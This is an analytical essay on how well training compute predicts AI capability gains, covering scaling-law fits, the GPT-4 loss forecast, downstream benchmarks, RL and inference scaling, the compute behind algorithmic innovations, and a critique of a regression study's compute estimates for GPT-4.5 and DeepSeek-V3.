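These smooth curves are also harder to fit than they look. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied their hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate). They found no scaling law when they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size. They could see one with 64 combinations, and it was accurate with 256. Smaller models were more sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

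Their laws extrapolated well across about one order of magnitude. Beyond that, the prediction depends more and more on E, and estimates of E varied greatly from one sample of runs to the next. This caused a problem when they compared two places to put the transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the signals inside the network at a steady size. The modern placement did better at every scale where the fit was trustworthy. But when they fitted a separate E for each design, the curves crossed somewhere beyond the tested sizes, and the older placement was predicted to do better from there on. With a shared E, the modern placement was predicted to stay ahead.

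### OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the most impressive extrapolation so far. OpenAI trained smaller models with the same method as GPT-4, using up to 10,000 times less compute, and measured their loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. It then fitted L = aC<sup>b</sup> + c to the results, where L is loss and C is training compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss with high accuracy, without using partial results from the run.

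This is a counterexample to the strong skeptical claim, at least for forecasters inside the company. If OpenAI had planned a run a tenth as large, the same formula would have given a higher loss, so the forecast depended on the planned compute. Outsiders could not have made this forecast, because OpenAI kept GPT-4's size, training compute and training method secret, and its charts show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Even someone who learned the true number of FLOP would still have needed the formula's a, b and c, which fits the weak claim very well.

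OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems that comes closer to testing a useful skill. It extrapolated from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

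The method works only on problems that every model in the family solves at least once, given enough attempts, because scores of zero show no trend to extrapolate. It therefore can't forecast abilities that the small models lack entirely, which are often the ones people most want to know about. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities were still hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, for example, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

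### From loss to useful ability

People want language models to write working code or answer questions correctly, and these abilities are less closely tied to loss than one might expect from the scaling laws.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked whether scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study improved as loss fell, following the simple curve that researchers normally assume. Scores followed that curve on 18 tasks (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear pattern.

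Scaling results also depended on how a study was set up. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, by their scores on a conversational question-answering task. RedPajama looked better when loss was measured on ordinary web text, but C4 looked better when it was measured on computer code. They also compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and found that three scaled differently between them. Scores on one set of common-sense questions went up and down in the first study but rose steadily in the second, which offered more answer choices.

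A task that improves with scale in a sudden jump still fails the test, because the jump can't be predicted from small models' results. The 39% is therefore not the share of tasks on which scale helps. Some failures may also come from the data. In one study, a reading task seemed to have no trend because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues say that they tested current practice and that better techniques may overcome the problem.

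*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probability that models put on wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the correct option 30% and no other option more than 25%, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct option 35% but a wrong one 40%, so it gets the question wrong even though its probability for the correct answer has gone up. Predicting the score therefore also requires predicting how the probabilities of the wrong answers change.

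The most direct reply comes from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and skipped the loss entirely. They fitted benchmark accuracy Q straight to training compute:

−log Q = A / C<sup>α</sup>

For multiple-choice tests, they first adjusted Q so that guessing scored zero. They fitted the curve on runs of up to 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP and used it to predict runs up to 6.7 times larger. Across twelve benchmarks, the average error was about 2 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on a set of school maths problems.

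They also argue that the usual method makes forecasts worse than they need to be. It first predicts loss from compute and then predicts the benchmark score from loss, and errors in the first step carry over into the second. In their comparison, the two-step methods missed by 4.4 to 4.7 points on average, while the direct method missed by 1.5.

The Apple results and the 39% figure are easier to reconcile than the papers' titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues used a single modern recipe on well-known benchmarks and left out runs that scored barely above chance. They report that accuracy is predictable only above an amount of compute that varies by task, and only while the mix of training data stays the same. When they trained on general web text alone, scores on maths and code dropped to about chance, although general question-answering still improved smoothly. The 2026 experiments by Lourie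 and colleagues also depend on keeping the data the same, because models with equal loss have about equal abilities if they learned from the same data, but not otherwise.

Companies constantly change their training data, and they keep training a model after it has learned to predict text. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this later stage, called post-training, can shift benchmark scores substantially even when the compute used for the first stage, called pretraining, stays the same.

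The extrapolations are also short. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, Apple's 6.7-fold extrapolation covers about fourteen months of growth. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tries to predict further ahead, from early checkpoints of a training run to one with eighteen times the compute, which is still less than two years of growth. OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation on HumanEval would cover more than four years, though only for problems that small models could sometimes solve.

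### Compute for reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning* (RL), a model attempts problems, and the training procedure makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. Developers usually do this after pretraining, and it is how they turn an ordinary language model into a reasoning model. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that the pass rate R follows an S-shaped curve as RL compute C grows:

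R = R<sub>0</sub> + (A − R<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub> / C)<sup>B</sup>)

R<sub>0</sub> is the pass rate at the start and A is its ceiling. C<sub>mid</sub> is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. As compute increases, the pass rate rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off.

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that adding RL compute improves performance little. He estimates that going from 20% to 80% on a benchmark commonly takes about 100 times more inference compute, and that the same gain from RL takes twice as many orders of magnitude, or about 10,000 times more compute. On the S-curve, if a score starts near zero and the ceiling is 100%, going from 20% to 80% takes 16<sup>1/B</sup> times the compute, which is about 10,000 when B is 0.3 but only about 100 when B is 0.6. If the ceiling is 70%, the score can't reach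 80% with any amount of RL compute.

Ord had to work mostly from a few charts that OpenAI had published for its own models, so his figure of 10,000 is a rule of thumb. Later work casts doubt on whether one number could apply to every model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now also covers the S-curve experiments, reports that they used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip). In these experiments, a larger model overtook a smaller one using a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute. The return on RL therefore depends on how good the model already is, and much of that quality comes from pretraining.

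The ceiling is also hard to locate. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a formula in which the score rises by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in compute. Both fit the observed runs almost perfectly, because the levelling-off usually begins at more compute than most researchers can afford. In the long run, however, the S-curve flattens while the other formula keeps rising. In the same experiments, predictions for maths were highly reliable up to twice the observed compute, while those for coding and planning were more erratic.

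Low returns mattered little while RL was a small part of training. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL compute adds only about 9% to the total. If RL and pretraining use equal compute, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. A forecaster tracking total training compute would hardly have noticed the first increase, even if it raised scores as much as the second.

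### Compute for inference

A developer can also raise scores after training is over, by letting a model reason for longer or make more attempts. For repeated attempts, researchers use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the usual pattern:

−log(pass@k) ≈ u × k<sup>−v</sup>

Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time with one attempt and v is 0.43. A hundred attempts then bring it to 80%, the same return as in Ord's estimate for inference compute. (With repeated attempts, somebody still has to pick out the correct one. This is easy if they can run the code and hard if they can't check the answer.)

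Krajewski and colleagues found that, on HumanEval, the return on extra attempts rises with training compute. A forecaster therefore can't estimate the benefit of inference compute separately and add it to the benefit of training.

### From one recipe to a company's hardware

Suppose a forecaster learns that a company will have ten times as many chips in three years. To use any of these formulas, she has to guess how many of the chips will go to the largest training run, how the company will divide the compute between pretraining and RL, and whether it will choose a model that is cheap to run. The amount of useful work per chip also changes. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

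She also needs the constants for a recipe that doesn't exist yet. The company can measure the constants for its current recipe, as OpenAI did before GPT-4. These may work well for a model it is about to train, but they will probably be out of date in three years. Chinchilla appeared only two years after Kaplan and colleagues published their formula, and its better split improved results about as much as doubling compute would have. Experiments that kept the 2020 recipe fixed could not have shown how soon such an improvement would come or how large it would be. To find that out, researchers have to change the recipe, for instance by removing innovations one at a time and measuring what each contributed at different scales.

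## Whether new methods depend on large amounts of compute

The case against predicting AI progress from computing power depends partly on how much compute researchers need to find better methods. If talented people can find them on modest machines, a forecaster learns little from the size of data centres. Data centre size is a more useful guide if finding a method takes large experiments, or if new methods help only in large models.

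### The case for ideas

*Reasons compute may not drive AI capabilities growth*, a forum post from late 2018, makes an early case that progress may come from new ideas rather than more compute. Its main evidence comes from DAWNBench, a contest that Stanford opened in October 2017 for training neural networks quickly and cheaply. In one event, teams trained a network to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. The baseline entry took 10 days and cost $1,112. Within a year, a team from fast.ai, a small research and teaching group, cut this to 18 minutes and $35.

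Better hardware explains some of the gain. The baseline ran on eight older chips and the winning entry on 128 newer ones, and the winners paid discounted rates for spare cloud capacity. But on a fixed set of eight chips, training time fell from 15 hours to 3 in four months. Researchers already knew the main techniques, such as starting with small copies of the images and using larger ones as training goes on. However, standard software didn't include these techniques by default, and adding them took engineering effort.

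The post's author reasons that researchers would have made the effort to speed up training if they had badly needed to, but they generally did not. They also tended to choose hyperparameters by trying every combination on a grid, although published methods needed far fewer runs. Both habits suggest that compute was plentiful, but the author remained "highly uncertain".

One commenter asked whether the 15-hour run had used 32-bit numbers. It had, and switching to 16-bit numbers should alone have made those chips more than five times faster, so the gain may only show software catching up with a new chip. The author agreed that this made the example less impressive. However, training on a single Google chip, which had used 16-bit numbers from the start, also became 4.5 times faster.

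Other commenters accepted the evidence but not the conclusion. People may leave known shortcuts unused because buying more compute is cheaper than paying engineers, so unused shortcuts don't show that compute is unimportant. ImageNet was also nearly solved by 2018 and took about a ten-thousandth of AlphaGo's compute, so researchers could have had plenty of compute for ImageNet but too little for harder problems.

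The most useful comment on this question is about whether researchers can tell in advance which ideas will work. If promising ideas are common but usually fail, progress depends on experiments, and a group with more compute can eliminate the bad ideas sooner. Progress depends instead on someone thinking of the right ideas if these are rare but usually succeed. DAWNBench doesn't show which is the case, because the contestants were mostly applying techniques that others had already shown to work.

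### What 36 innovations took to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open 2024 models from leading developers who described their training in detail. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and recorded the combined speed of the hardware.

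Developing the transformer took little compute. Its inventors used 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, counting all the variants they trained, on one machine with eight GPUs. That would take about sixteen days with the chips running at a third of their peak speed. The experiments behind Chinchilla took 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about 2,600 times as much.

Nine of the innovations took almost no operations because they could be tested without training a whole model, for example because they rearranged a calculation without changing its result. Some of the nine still needed a lot of hardware. One method for splitting training across many chips used the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

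Among the other 27, the number of operations used grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). Hardware capacity across the catalogue grew 2.1-fold a year. Computing speed per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more on their experiments.

Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a legal limit on compute. A cap of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of them, as would capping total operations at the number used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. He concludes that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

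Details in the catalogue make the figure for eight H100s look less reliable. Barnett found no hardware data for 13 of the 36 innovations, including nine of the eleven that used more than 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Eight H100s at a third of peak speed would need over a year to do 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The newest methods are also among those that used the most compute, with seven of the eight from 2024 above 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. So the share of innovations that a small group could develop today is probably well below half.

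Researchers may have used more compute than they needed. Barnett points out that people with less compute would run smaller experiments and abandon failures earlier. But his figures leave out some of the compute used to develop methods, because papers rarely report failed experiments, and later teams often do the compute-intensive work of checking that a method still helps in a large model. He also had to leave out the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

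### Gains that grow with scale

Barnett's count gives a tiny compute saving the same weight as a huge one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to measure how much each innovation contributed. They started from an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that better methods cut the compute needed for a given pretraining result by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

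They first ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one modern component at a time with an older one and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Moving the normalisation layers to their modern position cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A newer way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and different learning-rate schedules changed it by less than 5%.

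Measuring the savings from each change separately overstates their combined effect. For four of the modern changes, the separate results multiply to 3.55, but undoing all four together reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component does worse among modern ones than in its original setting, much as a Model T engine would do worse in a modern car than in a Model T.

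They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an earlier kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach the same loss. When they included other researchers' estimates for innovations they hadn't tested, the total rose to about 76, still far below 22,000.

This led them to ask whether some savings grow with the size of the training run. An innovation is *scale-independent* if it saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs, and *scale-dependent* if that proportion changes with scale. An experiment on a small model can therefore badly underestimate the value of a scale-dependent innovation.

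Researchers trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each family. Ten times the compute removed about 14% of the LSTM's reducible loss (the loss above the minimum any model could reach), compared with about 19% for the transformer. A transformer with 2017-style components improved almost as fast with added compute as a modern one. The benefit of switching from LSTMs to transformers therefore depended strongly on scale, while the benefit of later refinements appeared roughly independent of it.

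Finally, they extended the curves to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget. The table separates their measurements from their inferences.

| Change | Compute saved | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Four later refinements to the transformer, together | 1.33× | Measured in small models |
| LSTM to modern transformer | 7.9× | Measured in small models |
| Mixture of experts, better data, better tokenisers | 2×, 3×, 1.6× | Estimates from other studies |
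| LSTM to 2017-style transformer, at 2023 scale | 352× | Extrapolated |
| Chinchilla's split between model size and text, at 2023 scale | 3.7× | Calculated from the 2022 formula |
| All changes included, at 2023 scale | 3,360× | Mostly extrapolated |

Measured in orders of magnitude, the transformer and Chinchilla's split account for 88% of the 3,360-fold total. That total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues think the gap could come from better data, better tokenisers, many small innovations they didn't test, or errors in their curves.

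The figure of 352 is much less certain than the 7.9. The experiments stop at around 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, whereas Lourie and colleagues found in small-scale experiments that scaling laws were dependable over about one. If the gap between the two slopes is 25% larger or smaller, the total could range from 485 to 35,860, even with curves that match the measurements at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. Better settings might also have improved the LSTMs, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time learning how to scale LSTMs.

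The figure of 3.7 for Chinchilla was calculated with the faulty constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published. The corrected constants lower it to about 2.4, which hardly changes the overall split. The two scale-dependent changes also still made up the majority in every test that varied the slopes, so their large share is better supported than any of the totals.

The share may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network, is also scale-dependent. Gundlach and colleagues gave it a constant compute saving of about twofold, but Forethought cites one estimate of sevenfold at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and another of twentyfold at 10<sup>20</sup>. These two estimates disagree, but in both studies the saving grows with compute.

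### Compute and methods as joint causes

Scale dependence makes it hard to split progress between compute and methods. According to the fitted slopes, if a developer gives a transformer ten times the compute, an LSTM's compute must grow about 21-fold to keep up. The transformer's advantage therefore roughly doubles without any new invention. This extra gain can't be credited to compute or the transformer alone, because an LSTM wouldn't have achieved it with the same increase in compute, and the transformer achieved it only with that increase.

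The usual definition of effective compute multiplies compute by an algorithmic efficiency that is assumed not to depend on scale. If efficiency rises with compute, a chart of "algorithmic progress" partly shows growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers, if the models are assumed to always need half as much compute as those transformers.

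This matters most when compute stops growing. Forethought uses figures from the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues to compare two scenarios for 2017 to 2025. With the actual growth in compute, better methods reduced the compute needed by a factor of 21,400. If every training run had stayed at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, the same methods would have reduced it by a factor of only 155. Both numbers depend on extrapolation, but the gap is large. In the earlier worked example, s stood for progress that would continue whatever happened to compute. Much of the progress counted in s would slow if compute growth slowed, so a forecaster should respond more strongly to news of a slowdown than the example suggested.

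*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises the same problem for estimates of how much research effort contributes to progress, since the software gains in the years those estimates cover may have been possible only because compute was growing so fast.

Compute can also affect which methods researchers discover. According to Forethought, Chinchilla's split of compute between model size and training data does no better than the older advice until training runs exceed about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. Researchers who could train only small models would have seen little reason to switch, and might have rejected a method that helps only at larger scales. More compute makes such a method easier to notice, because even a clumsy version of it will beat a carefully tuned older method.

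A group with little compute can still sometimes see that one method improves faster with scale than another, even if only a larger group can check how far the improvement goes. Gundlach and colleagues found such a difference between LSTMs and transformers in models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and their final experiments took three days on eight chips. However, they knew what to look for, which helps, and they couldn't determine the size of the gain at large scale.

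### Can researchers replace experiments?

A company short of compute might design its experiments more carefully, or learn more from small ones. The two versions of the model that Whitfill and Wu fitted to company records gave opposite answers on how well this works. Both infer the answer from prices, since computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute can probably do much of the work that people would otherwise do, and vice versa. The basic equation is

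ln(K / H) = σ × ln(w / p) + constant

Here K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how strongly companies shift between staff and compute when their relative price changes. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute goes with 2% more compute per employee. Researchers and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is near zero, extra researchers achieve almost nothing without more compute.

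The raw-compute version of the model uses the equation as it stands. The frontier-experiments version assumes that researchers need tests close to the size of the largest models, so the relevant quantity is the number of such tests a company can afford. Computing operations have become cheaper, but the largest models have grown so quickly that the price of one near-frontier test has risen faster than wages. This version adds training compute to the equation to account for that.

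| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All companies and years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

(The model doesn't allow a negative σ. Whitfill and Wu treat the main estimate of −0.10 as indistinguishable from zero.)

With the raw-compute version, Whitfill and Wu estimate that compute and labour are strong substitutes in the full data. However, the estimated elasticity of substitution falls below 1, which would make them complements, when they calculate compute prices differently. For the years since 2020, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out complements. The full dataset has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

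The frontier-experiments results are more consistent, but that may partly be a result of how the data were constructed. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments for every company in every year. Training compute then appears on both sides of the equation and explains nearly all the variation, which leaves little for prices to explain. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training compute has changed a lot.

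Taken strictly, the frontier-experiments version also implies that small experiments are nearly useless, yet companies still rely on a transformer design that its inventors developed on one machine. Whitfill and Wu account for this by allowing researchers to extrapolate from smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of the full size is as informative as a full-size one, a company can run a thousand times as many tests with the same compute. But scale dependence makes it uncertain how often such small tests are reliable.

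*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides more direct evidence by testing how well people and AI models choose experiments. On each of eight AI research tasks, a person or model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one H100. The expert baseline was the best human attempt on each task, from a group of 24 experts. Jaffe and Sherburn paired model attempts with this baseline and measured how efficiently each side reached the weaker of the two final scores. By this measure, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

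Better judgement can therefore replace some experimental compute, at least on tasks with quick feedback and a single chip. It reduces running time on the same hardware, and Jaffe and Sherburn caution that a larger cluster can't simply replace more rounds of learning from results. They also didn't test whether the solutions would still work in a model trained with a million times more compute, the scale at which the frontier-experiments version predicts a bottleneck.

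Whitfill and Wu still treat the question as open. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), they and their co-authors treat experimental compute as a possible bottleneck and ask AI companies to publish how they divide R&D spending among staff, data, experiments and running models. Those figures would replace the assumed one-third share, but they wouldn't by themselves show which version of the model is right.

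### Whose compute matters

Garfinkel suggested in a footnote that the amount of compute typically available to talented researchers may matter more than the largest training runs. The transformer supports this only in part. Many groups in 2017 could have afforded one machine with eight graphics chips, so a lack of compute wasn't what kept most of them from inventing it. A survey of ordinary laboratories would have shown that they could afford the compute for such a discovery, but not when someone would make it. The skeptic therefore has a good point about the timing of discoveries that need little compute.

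The benefits of the transformer did depend on compute, and the groups with the most compute gained the most. If the extrapolation is even roughly right, switching to transformers gained someone training small models perhaps a factor of ten, and someone training the largest models in 2023 a factor of hundreds. A forecast for the leading models therefore needs data on the largest training runs, even if every important idea comes from a small laboratory.

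The compute researchers typically have could still affect how many new ideas they produce. Barnett's catalogue can't be used to measure this effect because it lists only successes, which omits groups that had the same hardware and found nothing. Of the 36 innovations in the catalogue, 29 came from industry, but companies also employ many of the best researchers, so their larger computers may not be the reason.

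A reader of Garfinkel's post worried that "big compute" and "small compute" research might diverge and slow progress. This is more plausible now than it was in 2018 because new methods require more compute. If the trends in Barnett's catalogue continue, by 2028 the median innovation will involve hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, and those that require training runs will typically use 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A forecaster would then want to know how many groups can run experiments of that size. Average compute across all laboratories would be a poor substitute, because giving every university group a few more chips would raise the average without enabling any more groups to run those experiments.

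## Statistical comparisons across models

Researchers can also collect finished models from many developers, record each model's training compute and test score, and look for a relationship between the two. This gives an average return to compute across the recipes developers actually used. Experiments that hold one recipe fixed can't show how much compute has contributed across the whole field, because developers keep changing their recipes.

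Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They asked whether good models perform well because of compute, methods shared across the field, or a company's private techniques (the "secret sauce"). Compute data is more useful to forecasters if compute explains more of the performance.

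### How the comparison works

The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam questions, adjusted so that guessing scores zero. For training compute, Mertens and colleagues used the standard formula, 6 × parameters × tokens. They then fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>c</sub> log<sub>10</sub>(c) + δ<sub>t</sub> + ν<sub>j</sub> + ε<sub>i</sub>

The left side is the *log-odds* of the score y. A score of 80% has odds of 80 to 20, or 4, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 4. Log-odds can keep rising while the score itself stops at 100%. On the right, β<sub>0</sub> is a constant, and the other terms are as follows:

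- β<sub>c</sub> log<sub>10</sub>(c) is the contribution of training compute, c.
- δ<sub>t</sub> is the contribution of the release date. There are three periods of nine to twelve months, and all models from one period get the same value, so this term stands for progress that everyone shares.
- ν<sub>j</sub> is the developer's contribution, or secret sauce. Ten major developers have a value each, and the rest share three values according to the typical size of their models.
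- ε<sub>i</sub> is whatever remains unexplained about a single model, such as unusually good fine-tuning.

The fitted value of β<sub>c</sub> is 0.79. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e<sup>0.79</sup>, or 2.2. A model that scores 50% has odds of 1, so with ten times the compute its odds become 2.2 and its score about 69%. Another tenfold increase raises the score to 83%. The slope has a standard error of 0.19, so the score after the first tenfold increase could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 76%.

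Dividing any of the other terms by 0.79 converts it into orders of magnitude of compute. The release-date term rose by 0.69 between the first period and the last, or 0.88 orders of magnitude of compute, so a typical developer in the last period could match an early model with 7.5 times less compute. The developer terms vary more. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's used it only 2.3 times as efficiently.

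Models from the same developer and period also differ a great deal in how efficiently they use compute. A model at the 10th percentile of efficiency needs 41 times as much compute as a model at the 90th percentile to perform equally well. Suppose a company's typical model scores 50% and the spread is even. With the same compute, its less efficient models would score around 35% and its more efficient ones around 65%. This gap is larger than the effect of a tenfold increase in compute, so knowing how much compute a company will use for its next model isn't enough to predict the score very precisely.

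### Why compute explains 32% in one comparison and nearly everything in another

Across all 809 models, compute accounts for about 32% of the variation in log-odds. Developers account for 14%, the release period for about 7%, and individual models for the remaining 47%. To get these shares, Mertens and colleagues added compute, release period and developer to the regression in every possible order and credited each with its average improvement to the fit (a *Shapley decomposition*).

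The result is different at the frontier, where the estimated contribution of compute is larger than the whole improvement. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. This is a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7 and the developer +0.3, while the term for the individual model contributed −1.3.

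Both results can be right, because the share of the difference that compute explains depends on how much compute varies among the models compared. Similarly, age explains nearly all of the difference in height between an adult and a toddler, but almost none of it between two adults. The full sample contains many models with similar compute. Most come from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, and 770 of the leaderboard's entries derive from 211 base models. When a fine-tuned version had no token count, Mertens and colleagues gave it the count of its base model. Two such versions of the same base model have identical compute in the data, so compute can't explain any difference between them. By contrast, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 are 3.7 orders of magnitude apart in compute, and 3.7 × 0.79 is 2.9.

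The headline claim that compute explains 80 to 90% of frontier performance comes from a separate calculation. Mertens and colleagues also broke down each model's score individually, attributing 77% of Llama 2 70B's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. These shares depend on the baseline amount of compute. The regression coefficients reproduce both percentages with a baseline of about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, a tiny amount for a language model. A baseline of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would change them to about 34% and 78%. The breakdown of the change from one model to the other is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a baseline.

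### How much compute did GPT-4.5 use?

That breakdown relies heavily on frontier compute having grown by 3.7 orders of magnitude, or about 5,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues get this figure by comparing Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained with about 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, with GPT-4.5, which they put at about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4.5.

This is almost certainly far too high. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about a sixtieth as much. The list's largest figure was 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>, for xAI's Grok-3, and the later estimate for Grok 4 is only slightly higher. According to Transformer, even GPT-5 would have needed just 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to continue the growth in compute from one GPT model to the next.

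Hardware estimates also imply a much lower figure. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Large runs typically reach 30 to 50% of peak speed, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its methods. Together, these ranges give between 1 × 10<sup>26</sup> and 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Even 100,000 chips running at full speed for 165 days would have done only 1.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, about a third of the study's figure.

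Mertens and colleagues took sizes and token counts for 16 models, mostly closed ones, from LifeArchitect, a website by the independent analyst Alan D. Thompson (not Neil Thompson, the study's co-author). They knew of no other source for large closed models, and they warn that these estimates are very uncertain. One likely source of error is that the site's *Models Table* lists total parameters for mixture-of-experts models, while the compute formula should include only the parameters that are active for each token.

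The study makes this mistake with at least one model whose details are public. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, as the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports. With active parameters the formula gives 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and with total parameters it gives 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Mertens and colleagues have 10<sup>25.8</sup>, which is the second number and 18 times too high. The chips couldn't have done that much work. DeepSeek used 2.788 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, and even at their full 8-bit speed these would have managed only about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. (GPT-4.5's design is secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of its excess has the same cause.)

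The error also undermines the study's main safeguard, in which Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 LifeArchitect models. This left DeepSeek-V3 as the best model of the last period. Its score of 73.2% is 1.8 log-odds above that of Llama 2 70B, and compute appeared to contribute 1.5 of this. (Their table gives the total as 2.5, but that is the figure for GPT-4.5 and doesn't fit DeepSeek-V3's score.) DeepSeek-V3 actually used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which would account for less than 0.5 log-odds, or a quarter of the improvement, at the same slope.

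DeepSeek-V3 also supports the skeptic's case, because ranking it against Llama 3.1 405B by training compute would have put the two models in the wrong order. DeepSeek-V3's base version beat Llama 3.1 405B on most of the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, yet Epoch AI estimates that Meta's model took 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, more than eleven times as much.

### Compute figures that come from test scores

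The estimates for closed models are also partly circular. Alan Thompson (2026) explains that he estimates a closed model's size from its price, the hardware its developer could have used, and jumps in scores on benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro. If a high MMLU-Pro score leads him to a high estimate, a regression will then show that models with more compute score higher on MMLU-Pro.

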